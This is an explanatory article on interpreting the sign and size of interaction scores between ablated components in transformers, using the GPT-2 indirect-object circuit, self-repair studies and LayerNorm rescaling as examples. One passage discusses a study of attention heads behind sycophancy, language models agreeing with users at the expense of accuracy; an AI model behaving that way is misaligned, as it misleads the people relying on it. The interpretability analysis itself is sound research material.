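# Reading the Sign and Size of Interaction Scores Between Ablated Network Components

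## What an interaction score between two ablated components measures

An interaction score measures how much the effect of switching off two parts of a neural network together differs from the sum of the effects of switching off each one alone. Researchers use it in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which internal parts of a trained network produce a given behaviour, and how. A standard test in that field is ablation, in which researchers overwrite the output of one part, let the rest of the network run, and measure how much worse the network does at some task. Testing parts one at a time misses any effect that depends on two of them at once, which an interaction score measures.

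GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, should continue the text "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Suppose two parts of the model, attention heads A and B, both contribute to that answer, and a researcher scores the model by how strongly it favours "Mary" over "John". Measuring the interaction between the heads takes four runs. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

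| Head A | Head B | Score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 3.0 |
| intact | ablated | 2.5 |
| ablated | intact | 2.0 |
| ablated | ablated | 0.5 |

The interaction score is the model's score with both heads intact, minus its two scores with one head ablated, plus its score with both ablated: 3.0 − 2.5 − 2.0 + 0.5 = −1.0. We add back the 0.5 because both of the middle scores include it, so subtracting them removes it twice.

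The same result can be expressed as damage, the amount by which an ablation lowers the score. Ablating A lowers the score by 1.0, ablating B lowers it by 0.5, and ablating both lowers it by 2.5, which is 1.0 more than the sum of the two single damages. This surplus, called the excess damage, is the interaction score with its sign reversed. Some papers, including *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), report excess damage instead of the interaction score.

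### Components, baselines and metrics

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared channel. The network first writes a representation of each token into it, and then every attention head and MLP block reads from the stream and adds its output back. An attention head carries information from one token position to another, and researchers say it "attends to" the positions it draws on most. An MLP block works on one position at a time.

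A component is any part of the network that can be ablated on its own. It is usually a head or an MLP block, but it can also be a single neuron or a learned feature, which is a pattern in the network's activity extracted by a separately trained model. The number of pairs to test depends on this choice. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, which gives 144 heads and 10,296 pairs of heads. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, both counted from zero.) Li and Subramani's five main models have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

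Ablating a component means replacing its activation, the output it computes on a given input, with a reference value called the ablation baseline. Later components then run on the altered stream. Three kinds of baseline are common. Suppose a head has written "Mary" at the last position of the example sentence.

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros, so the head adds nothing at all.
- Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over a dataset. The average no longer singles out Mary, but it may still carry the information that the next word is a name.
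- Resample ablation puts in the head's output on some other prompt, say one about Alice, so the head now writes a definite but wrong name.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer baselines taken from another prompt, because the researcher can choose that prompt to control which information changes. Using a different baseline can change the sign of an interaction score.

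The interaction score can also depend on the metric, the number the researcher uses to score the output. In its last step, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". A logit difference of 2 makes "Mary" about 7.4 times as probable as "John", however much probability goes to other words such as "him" or "the". The probability of "Mary" also depends on those other words, so a component that raises the logits of both names equally raises the probability of "Mary" without changing the logit difference.

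### The formula

Write v(S) for the score on the task when the components in the set S are intact and the other components under study are ablated. This is the value function. Call the two components of interest i and j, and let C be the context: those of the remaining components that stay intact throughout the test. Then the interaction score is

Δij(C) = v(C∪{i,j}) − v(C∪{i}) − v(C∪{j}) + v(C)

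where C∪{i} means the context together with i. In the invented example C was everything in the model apart from heads A and B, which is the usual choice and the one that people tend to leave unstated. It could equally be a small set of heads, with all the others ablated, or the empty set.

The formula comes from the theory of cooperative games, in which v gives the worth of a coalition of players. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, call it the discrete derivative of the pair and read it as a change in what one member contributes. Grouping the four terms differently makes that visible:

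Δij(C) = [v(C∪{i,j}) − v(C∪{j})] − [v(C∪{i}) − v(C)]

The first bracket is the contribution of i while j is intact, and the second is the contribution of i while j is ablated. Their difference is how much the contribution of i changes when the researcher restores j. With the numbers above, head A contributes 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 when B is intact and 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 when B is ablated, so restoring B lowers A's contribution by 1.0. Head B contributes 0.5 when A is intact and 1.5 when A is ablated, which gives the same score of −1.0. The score is symmetric, so it does not show which head responds to the other. It is also possible that neither does, since a third component that reads both could produce the same score.

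If the task score is a plain sum of one term for each component, every interaction score is zero, because i adds the same amount with or without j. If the task score is a product, x times y, the four runs give an interaction score of (x − x′)(y − y′), where x′ and y′ are the values that the ablations put in. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris work through a similar sum and product in a post on attributing model behaviour to interactions, and conclude that anyone who measures only single effects has assumed that the interactions are zero.

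A pair has one score for each context, so two heads out of 144 have 2^142 scores. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, which also come from game theory, are weighted averages of Δij(C) over all contexts. The Banzhaf index weights every context equally, while the Shapley index gives the same total weight to each context size.

### The IOI circuit and the heads that single ablations missed

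Much of the evidence on interactions between components comes from one small part of GPT-2. The sentence about John, Mary and the milk is an example of indirect object identification (IOI). In an IOI sentence, two names appear, one of them (the subject) appears again, and the model should finish with the other (the indirect object). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured GPT-2 small on more than 100,000 such sentences. The mean logit difference was 3.56, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name had a mean probability of 49%.

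They then traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, called the IOI circuit. Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The table lists the groups of heads roughly in the order information passes through them.

| Group | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about the first "John" to the position of the next word, "and" |
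| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | at the second "John", attend to that "and" and so register where the first "John" stands |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", attend straight to the first and register its position |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | carry this signal to the last word, where it turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | at the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
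| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | attend in the same way, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | contribute little in the intact model, more once the Name Movers are gone |

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They computed the means over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. No name repeats in those sentences, so the means carry no information that a name was repeated in the original sentence. Why the model has Negative Name Movers is an open question. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads make the model less confident in its prediction, which limits the loss when the prediction is wrong.

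An unexpected result led to the heads in the last row of the table. Wang and colleagues had worked backwards from the output, altering one head at a time to find those with a large direct effect on the logits. They found the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers this way. To check for copies they had missed, they ablated all three Name Movers at once. This should have severely disrupted the behaviour, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the search in the ablated model, they found other heads now supplying the name. They kept the eight strongest that belonged to no other group, using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like Name Movers, two copy both names, and two follow the subject.

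Single ablations miss such heads, and more data would not fix this. While the Name Movers are intact, a backup head adds little, so removing it has little effect. The Name Movers look weak too, because the backups compensate for most of the effect of removing them. MacLeod and colleagues give an everyday example. A language classifier still outputs "French" when any one word of a long French sentence is replaced with an English one, but its output changes when all the words are replaced.

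Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They construct a case in which a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component match on every individual measurement in the intact model (activation, gradient and single-ablation effect), and differ only after the primary components are removed. In their runs on IOI, ablating the three Name Movers reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, while ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

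An interaction score measures what the single ablations leave out. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) used resample ablation and treated the three Name Movers as one component. Head 10.2, a backup, contributed 0.05 to the logit difference with the Name Movers intact and 0.31 with them ablated, an interaction score of −0.26. The paper reports this as +0.26 because it calculates scores from damages. However, the "backup" label is a poor guide to individual heads. The contributions of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers, changed by at most 0.02 when the Name Movers were ablated.

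Wang and colleagues' tables contain most of a four-run test for one pair, the Previous Token heads 2.2 and 4.11. The circuit's other 24 heads are left intact, and all heads outside the circuit are ablated. The logit difference is 2.28 without head 2.2, 1.75 without head 4.11 and 1.31 without either. For the run with both intact, the paper gives two conflicting values. Its main comparison of the circuit with the model implies 3.10, which makes the interaction score +0.38. The table that lists the ablations gives 2.62 for the whole circuit, which makes the score −0.10. It is unclear which value goes with the other three runs, so the sign of the interaction is unclear too.

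Because a score this small is computed from four larger numbers, it is reliable only if the runs differ in nothing but the state of the two heads. Comparisons between papers need the same care. For the same model and task, Wang and colleagues start from an intact logit difference of 3.56 and Gong and colleagues from 2.57, presumably because their prompts differ. An interaction score therefore depends on the network, metric, ablation baseline, context and set of prompts, as well as on the two heads.

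## Which sign means complements and which means substitutes

In two invented networks, only components i and j matter. Each network scores 1 if it answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The AND network needs both components to answer correctly, and the OR network needs at least one.

| Component i | Component j | AND network | OR network |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 | 1 |
| intact | ablated | 0 | 1 |
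| ablated | intact | 0 | 1 |
| ablated | ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction score | | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

In the AND network, i contributes 1 while j is intact and 0 once j is ablated, so the two are complements and the score is positive. In the OR network, i contributes 0 while j is intact and 1 once j is ablated, so they are substitutes and the score is negative.

Measuring the damage from ablation, rather than the network's score, reverses both signs. In the AND network, ablating either component lowers the score by 1, so the single damages add up to 2. Ablating both also lowers it by only 1, because the score cannot fall further, so the excess damage is 1 − 2 = −1. In the OR network, ablating either component alone does no damage, but ablating both lowers the score by 1, so the excess damage is +1.

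### Converting between the conventions

The reversal holds for any four scores. Let Di and Dj be the damages from ablating i and j alone, and Dij the damage from ablating both, with everything else in the model intact. Write v(ij) for the score with both intact, v(i) and v(j) for the scores with only one intact, and v(0) for the score with neither. Then

Di = v(ij) − v(j), Dj = v(ij) − v(i), Dij = v(ij) − v(0)

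and subtracting the single damages from the joint damage gives

Dij − Di − Dj = −v(ij) + v(i) + v(j) − v(0) = −Δij

The proof works only if all four runs use the same context. Damages measured in the full model do not determine an interaction score measured with most of the other heads ablated.

Researchers can also start with both components ablated and restore them. The gain from restoring both, minus the two single gains, is +Δij. In the AND network, restoring either component alone gains nothing, and restoring both gains 1. So a joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects indicates complements when components are restored and substitutes when they are ablated. Cooperative game theory builds coalitions by adding players, which is probably why its vocabulary is misleading for ablation experiments.

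| Quantity reported | In terms of the interaction score | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction score | Δ | positive | negative |
| Joint gain from restoring, minus the single gains | Δ | positive | negative |
| Excess damage | −Δ | negative | positive |
| Excess damage divided by the summed single damages | −Δ / (Di + Dj) | negative | positive |
| Joint damage divided by the summed single damages | 1 − Δ / (Di + Dj) | below 1 | above 1 |

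The last two rows assume that the single damages add up to a positive number.

These readings apply only to pairs. For three components, the analogous term is the joint effect minus the single and pairwise terms. This term is +1 both for a network that needs all three components and for a network that needs only one of them, no matter which, so its sign doesn't show whether the components depend on each other or back each other up.

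### Why joint damage below the sum looks like redundancy

Two components are not necessarily redundant when ablating both does less damage than the sum of their separate damages. Overlap indicates redundancy when it is between the components' contributions to the score. For example, two copies of the same signal overlap in what they contribute, since either copy alone raises the score from 0 to 1 and both together raise it no higher.

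Ablation, however, measures what a working model loses. Removing one of two copies does no damage, so there are no single damages to overlap. Damages overlap when each ablation breaks the same thing. In the IOI circuit, an induction head uses information that a Previous Token head has copied forward. In a pure chain of this kind, both links are necessary rather than redundant, because removing either one stops the signal. Removing the other afterwards makes no further difference.

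A floor under the score has the same effect. Suppose a model answers 90% of some four-option questions correctly, and ablating either of two unrelated components brings it down to 30%. Ablating both can hardly push it far below the 25% that guessing would achieve, so the joint damage is about 65 points against a sum of 120. Joint damage below the sum therefore points to serial dependence or to saturation, and joint damage above the sum points to backup. (A ceiling on the score can imitate backup, for much the same reason.)

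Subtracting Dj from Dij gives the damage from ablating i once j is already gone. Comparing this damage with Di distinguishes complements from substitutes without a sign convention. The damage is larger than Di when i and j back each other up, and smaller when they are links in the same chain.

### Three papers that read an undershoot as redundancy

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* includes a test of this kind on medical language models. The researchers ablated a set of attention heads, then a set of "anchors" (MLP neurons on which the model's answers to medical exam questions depend), then both sets together. In AlphaMed-8B, the damage was 5.557 from ablating the heads, 2.071 from the anchors, and 5.822 from both. The separate damages add up to 7.628, which is 1.806 more than the joint damage. The paper reports this as a synergy of −1.806 and a ratio of −0.237 (the synergy divided by the sum).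 It calls negative synergy "redundancy", on the grounds that overlapping effects make the joint effect smaller than the sum.

The interaction score is defined as excess damage, so it is +1.806. The table does not name its metric. Elsewhere the paper measures drops in a logit margin, the logit difference against the strongest wrong option, and if these numbers are such drops, the label conflicts with the algebra. On that reading, ablating the anchors lowers the margin by 2.071 when the heads are intact, but only by 5.822 − 5.557 = 0.265 when the heads are already ablated. If the anchors backed up the heads, ablating them would do more damage once the heads were gone, but the effect shrinks by almost nine-tenths. Anyone who trusted the label and deleted the anchors as redundant, with the heads intact, would lower the margin by the full 2.071.

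A floor seems unlikely, since another experiment in the same paper implies an average intact margin of about 27.6 for this model. Some form of dependence is a better guess, perhaps with anchors acting on the heads' output. But that guess rests on one measurement without error bars, and the researchers decline to interpret the smaller values, between −0.360 and +0.248, from five other models.

The same reading carries more weight in a study of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated learned features in groups of three. He tested eight triplets in all seven combinations, on 200 cells each, and recorded the effects on features in a late layer. His earlier work on 20 pairs of features from shared biological pathways had given a median "redundancy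 ratio" of 0.74. For triplets from a shared pathway the ratio fell to 0.59. His wording leaves it slightly unclear which way up the fraction goes, but he calls values below 1 subadditive, so it must be the joint effect divided by the sum. (On that scale, AlphaMed-8B's −0.237 becomes 0.763, very close to his figure for pairs.)

Of 5,000 downstream effects, 4,703 fell below the sum and only seven exceeded it. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are ablated, and that the model contains no gates that need several of these features at once. He reasons that two features must already account for most of the pathway's contribution, because ablating a third adds almost nothing (the median addition ranged from 0.006 to 0.184 across the triplets).

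But a gate that needs several features would also behave this way. If a downstream feature switches on only when A, B and C are all active, ablating any one of them switches it off, and ablating the other two changes nothing. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the individual effects is then 1/2 for a pair and 1/3 for a triplet, so it falls as the group grows. With three interchangeable copies, the first two ablations would do no damage and the third would do all of it, so the joint effect would exceed the sum. The near-absence of effects above the sum is therefore evidence against backup among these features, but it does not rule out AND-like gates.

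The results don't establish such gates either, because the ratio alone doesn't identify its cause. Kendiukhov measures how far an ablation shifts other features, and in his circuit maps he counts shifts in either direction. If the ratio adds up the sizes of the shifts, two ablations that push a downstream feature in opposite directions will give a ratio below 1 even if they don't interact. A downstream feature that is already off cannot go any lower, which would also reduce the joint effect.

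The choice of metric matters even more in work on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted Gemma-2-9B-it to play three kinds of agreeable person and zero-ablated attention heads in each role. They divided the joint effect of ablating several heads by the sum of the heads' individual effects. For their six highest-ranked heads, the ratio was between 0.17 and 0.24, which they attribute to the heads compensating for each other. They also tested six pairs of heads and called three redundant (0.16 to 0.28) and three synergistic (1.43 to 1.74).

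Jain and colleagues measured effects by the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after ablation. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive for a change in any direction, so it doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change. If the effects were ordinary damages, the labels would be the wrong way round, because ablating heads that covered for one another would do little damage singly and a lot together, giving a ratio above 1.

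If two heads add to the logits without interacting and push the output equally hard in the same direction, ablating both moves the output twice as far as ablating one. This makes the divergence four times as large, so the ratio is 2. If they push equally hard in opposite directions, ablating both leaves the output unchanged, and the ratio is 0. So for small changes, a pair with no interaction in the logits can have any ratio between 0 and 2. All six of the published pairs fall in that range.

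One of the "redundant" pairs looks like a case of opposing pushes. Ablating head 22.11 alone gave a divergence of 0.011, and ablating it together with head 22.10 gave 0.004, so the second ablation seems to have moved the output back towards the original. Neither a pure chain nor a pair of backups could do that. The group of six heads is harder to classify. Six equal links in one chain would give a ratio of 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the bottom of the reported range, but opposing pushes could give the same ratio. The ratios don't support describing these heads as substitutes for each other.

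### Opposite signs within one paper

Sign conventions can differ even within one paper. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report two interaction quantities, INT and xINT, whose signs mean opposite things.

INT measures the interaction between one component and the rest of the model. The researchers run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one with different names, and measure how much the component's original activation contributes in each setting. INT is the contribution in the original setting minus the contribution in the corrupted one, so it has the form of +Δ. Head 9.9, a Name Mover, contributes 0.294 to the logit difference when the rest of the model is processing the original prompt and 2.575 when it is processing the corrupted one, which gives an INT of −2.281. In the original setting, the rest of the model therefore makes up for most of what head 9.9 would otherwise add.

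xINT concerns components ablated together, and for a pair it equals −Δ. This is the quantity behind the +0.26 for the backup head 10.2 and the Name Movers. A negative INT and a positive xINT both mean here that something else can do the component's job.

The sign conventions of INT and xINT follow from the equations they appear in. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use INT to split a component's effect in the original run into its effect in the corrupted run plus a remainder. They use xINT to split the total damage from a group of ablations into single damages plus remainders, so those remainders are excess damage. Each convention makes sense in its own equation, but a table with INT and xINT side by side needs a note on signs, and nobody should average or rank the two together.

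### Harmful components

So far, "complements" has corresponded to dependence and "substitutes" to backup because both components in each pair helped with the task. This no longer holds when one of them hurts performance.

Head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the right name. In tests by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, ablating it raised the logit difference by 1.25, which counts as damage of −1.25. When they had already ablated head 8.6, one of the S-Inhibition heads that steer attention away from the wrong name, ablating 10.7 raised the logit difference by only 0.62. The excess damage is −0.62 − (−1.25) = +0.63, so the interaction score is −0.63, the same sign as in the OR network.

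Head 10.7 needs 8.6 to do its full harm, presumably because without the steering it singles out "Mary" less clearly and so lowers the "Mary" logit less. The pair is serially dependent, like the AND network, but the effect that depends on both heads is a loss. The heads still count as substitutes under the formal definition, because 10.7's contribution is lower with 8.6 intact (−1.25) than without it (−0.62), but they are not redundant, since neither backs up the other. All eight pairings of an S-Inhibition head with a Negative Name Mover have this sign, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that such pairs do not fit the usual AND/OR picture.

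Two further invented networks show the problem in its simplest form. Here the components lower the score from 0 to −1.

| What the pair does | Both intact | One intact | Neither intact | Interaction score | Each single damage | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only if both are intact | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Helps if either is intact | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harms only if both are intact | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
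| Harms if either is intact | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

A positive score can mean either dependence or backup, and so can a negative score. Readers need the damages to distinguish these four cases, so they can't interpret interaction scores published without them.

Heads 8.6 and 10.7 are a mixed case, because 8.6 helps with the task overall but also feeds 10.7, which harms it. Ablating 10.7 raises 8.6's contribution by 0.63, which could pass for backup if one looked at 8.6 alone. But information passes from layer 8 to layer 10 and not back, so only 10.7 can change its behaviour in response to the other head. If a later head depends on an earlier one, its effect should shrink in absolute size when the earlier one is ablated, and if it is a backup, its effect should grow. The effect of 10.7 halves when 8.6 is ablated, which fits dependence, and the effect of 10.2 grows when the Name Movers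 are ablated, which fits backup. Neither description fits when an effect changes sign. For example, 10.7 does harm in the intact model but helps once the Name Movers are ablated, when removing it lowers performance by 0.27.

Mixed cases also occur outside GPT-2. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, ablating only the attention heads slightly improved the score for two of the six medical models, AlphaMed-7B and Meditron. The paper's labels of coupling and redundancy would be hard to apply to those two models even if the interactions had been large.

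### Synergy and redundancy in information theory

Information theory uses "synergy" and "redundancy" differently, to describe statistical dependence between recorded quantities. Some papers apply these meanings to attention heads. A researcher can compute both by recording a network as it runs, without ablating anything or scoring a task.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is never negative, and it is zero for independent variables. Suppose components i and j respond to the same word, so they are always on or off together. Knowing one then tells you the other, and their mutual information is as high as it can be. The rest of the network might need both, which makes them complements with an interaction score of +1, or only one, which makes them substitutes with a score of −1. The recordings are identical in both cases, because the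 cases differ only in how the rest of the network uses the signals. Two components that vary independently could also be complements or substitutes.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, describes a calculation of this type in terms of cooperative games. He recorded which tokens each head attended to most on 500 grade-school maths problems. The worth of a group of heads is the joint entropy of these records, a measure of how varied they are. He then computes Harsanyi dividends, the game-theory name for interaction terms that start from an empty coalition. For a pair of heads, his dividend equals their mutual information, so every pairwise value is positive, as he points out. He reads the high values in BERT's first layer as redundancy.

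In Bouchaffra's paper, a positive pairwise value means redundancy, although his framework introduces positive dividends as synergy. The usual dividend formula, applied to entropy, would give minus the mutual information. Bouchaffra reverses the sign for pairs in the main text and adds a general minus sign in an appendix. He reports negative values for every group of three heads and interprets those as redundancy too.

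The values may reflect the sample more than the heads. Nearly all the BERT pairs have a mutual information of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of the number of problems, 500. A pair gets this value if each head's record is different for every problem. Any record then identifies the problem, and therefore the other head's record, so the mutual information reaches the maximum that 500 examples allow. Under the formula in the appendix, a group of three such heads would automatically score −6.215. The one triple value given for GPT-2 is −5.403, which is close to that. Longer texts would produce unique records whether or not the heads had anything in common.

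Partial information decomposition divides the information more finely, splitting what two sources reveal about a target into a redundant part that either source gives, a unique part for each, and a synergistic part that only the two together give. For example, if the target is whether two coins landed the same way up, one coin reveals nothing without the other, so all of the information is synergistic.

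Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, apply a version of this to signals over time. They record the size of each head's output at every step while a model writes its answer. For each pair of heads, they estimate how much synergistic information at one step remains synergistic at the next, and how much redundant information remains redundant. They then average each estimate over a head's pairs and take the difference, which gives each head a single score. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the heads that lean towards synergy cluster in the middle layers.

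The target in this calculation is the two heads' own future activity, not the correct answer to the maths problem. Zhang and colleagues use ablation only afterwards, as a separate check on another model, Gemma3-12B-IT. Accuracy fell most when they removed the synergy-leaning heads, moderately when they removed random heads, and least when they removed the redundancy-leaning heads. The ranking seems to identify heads that matter for reasoning. But they removed heads cumulatively and measured total accuracy, so the check gives no interaction score for any pair. Two heads with a high synergy value could still be substitutes if ablated separately and then together.

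## What inside a transformer produces each sign

The sign of an interaction score shows whether a component contributes more or less when its partner is intact. Several mechanisms can cause either change, and in some of them no information passes between the two components. The table gives a small invented example of each.

| Mechanism | Both intact | Only i intact | Only j intact | Neither intact | Interaction score |
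|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: j passes on what i wrote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Threshold: a later neuron responds only if i and j both write | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Gating: i sets how much a later head attends to a word, j sets what it finds there | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | +1.0 |
| Saturation: i and j write the same signal, and a later neuron needs only one copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Backup: j writes only if i is missing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
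| Erasure: j cancels whatever i writes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Rescaling: i and j write the same signal, and the final LayerNorm rescales the total | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.52 |

The chain matches the threshold in all four runs, and saturation matches backup. A four-run test therefore can't distinguish the two mechanisms in either pair, however precise it is.

### Chains, gates and thresholds

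The IOI circuit contains many chains. In some, an S-Inhibition head passes on information from upstream Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how these two stages interact on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair consisted of an IOI sentence and a version with unrelated names, which supplied the replacement activations.

In all 36 pairings of the four S-Inhibition heads with the nine upstream heads, ablating both heads did less damage than the sum of the damages from ablating each one alone. The excess damage ranged from −0.004 to −0.503, so the interaction scores ranged from +0.004 to +0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

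The strongest link is between Induction head 5.5 and S-Inhibition head 8.6. Ablating 5.5 lowers the logit difference by 1.08, ablating 8.6 lowers it by 1.21, and ablating both lowers it by about 1.79. In a pure chain, ablating 8.6 after 5.5 would have no further effect. Here it lowers the logit difference by about another 0.71, presumably because 8.6 also takes input from the other upstream heads. The weakest link is between heads 2.2 and 7.3. Ablating 2.2 alone lowers the logit difference by only 0.06, so there is little damage for the two heads to share.

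Gating can produce a positive score for two components even if neither reads the other's output. An attention head multiplies the content at each position by its attention to that position. Suppose component i raises a later head's attention to "Mary" from 0.4 to 0.9, and component j raises the strength of the content there from 1 to 3. The later head's output is the product of attention and content strength, so the interaction score is (0.9 − 0.4) × (3 − 1) = 1.0. Components i and j could even be in the same layer. The score is positive because each component raises its factor. If i lowered the attention from 0.9 to 0.4 instead, the score would be −1.0.

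Thresholds come from activation functions such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-layer toy transformer with two heads that each write 1. A unit takes their sum, x, and computes ReLU(x − 1), which is 1 when both heads are intact and 0 otherwise. This gives an interaction score of +1.

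The score depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the unit outputs 1.8 with both heads and 0.8 with either one alone, so the score is only +0.2. A threshold of 1.8 also gives +0.2, because the two heads together barely exceed it. In every version, the two heads write exactly the same thing, yet they are complements. Duplicate signals can produce a positive score because the sign also depends on how later components respond to them.

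### Duplicates, backups and erasure

Chen and colleagues turn the same two heads into substitutes by changing only the unit that reads them. The new unit computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises to 1 and then stays flat. One head is enough to reach the flat part, so the score is −1. Attention can saturate in a similar way. If a later head already gives 99% of its attention to "Mary", a second component that directs attention there can add little.

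The two heads in this example are passive duplicates, meaning that neither changes its output when the other is ablated. An active backup does change its output because another component is missing, so it must come later in the network and read either that component's output or something the component affects.

A component can also compensate for an ablation by no longer cancelling the ablated component's output, rather than by replacing that output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish the two cases with toy models. In both, component i normally writes a value u, and ablating it leaves the final output unchanged. In their self-repair model, a later component j writes nothing while i is intact and writes u once i is gone, so the output is always u. In their erasure model, j writes −u while i is intact and nothing once i is gone, so the output is always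 zero.

Zero-ablating j as well completes the four runs, and the interaction score is −u in both models. Ablating j alone distinguishes them, because it does no damage when j is the backup but raises the output by u when j is the eraser. The eraser is an example of the harmful components discussed earlier.

### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

A transformer normalises the residual stream before it computes its logits. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the stream's mean and then divides the result by a number proportional to its length. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Every component can affect the length of the stream, and therefore how much the others contribute to the logits.

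Suppose two heads in the last layer each write 1 along the direction that raises the answer's logit. The rest of the stream has length 1 at right angles to that direction. With both heads intact, the stream has 2 along the answer direction and 1 across it, so its length is √(2² + 1²) = √5. Ignoring constant factors, the four normalised outputs are:

- both heads intact: 2/√5 = 0.894
- either head alone: 1/√2 = 0.707
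- neither head: 0/1 = 0

The interaction score is 0.894 − 0.707 − 0.707 + 0 = −0.52, and all of it comes from the change in the divisor. Neither head can receive the other's output, no later head or MLP block responds to them, and their outputs add exactly before normalisation. If the divisor stayed at √5 in every run, the final outputs would be 0.894, 0.447, 0.447 and 0, and the score would be zero.

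Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for this effect when the ablated component feeds only into the final normalisation:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S and S′ are the LayerNorm divisors before and after the ablation. A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit under the original divisor. In the example, ablating one head reduces the direct effect by 0.447. The divisor falls from √5 to √2, so S/S′ is 1.58. The first term adds 0.520 and the second subtracts 0.707, so the logit drops by only 0.187. The change in the LayerNorm divisor therefore offsets 0.26 of the 0.447 lost by ablating the head.

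The interaction is large here because the two heads make up most of the stream. If the rest of the stream had length 10 instead of 1, the score would be about −0.003, or 1.5% of the joint damage instead of 58%. The score would become positive, at +0.52, if the rest of the stream contributed −2 along the answer direction, so that restoring both heads brought the total from −2 to 0.

The two heads are substitutes under the formal definition, since each contributes 0.187 when the other is intact and 0.707 when it isn't. But they aren't redundant in the usual sense, which is that one component can supply what another supplied. When one head is deleted, the other writes exactly what it wrote before. The smaller divisor multiplies all the logits by the same factor (apart from fixed bias terms). This restores some of the model's confidence, but it doesn't replace the evidence the deleted head supplied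 or change which word ranks first.

The heads push in the same direction, but two heads can do that for unrelated reasons. One might make a word more likely because it fits the sentence's grammar, and the other because it fits the topic. It seems better to call such a pair "substitutes" and to keep "redundant" for components that can replace each other's information.

### What the studies of self-repair measured

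Much of the evidence for negative interactions comes from research on self-repair, in which later parts of a network partly compensate for an ablation. After Wang and colleagues found the IOI backups, McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its activations with ones from 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer.

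"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that, in its examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which it calls the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers lowered the top answer's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less once an attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of the compensation came from reduced suppression by the MLP layers.

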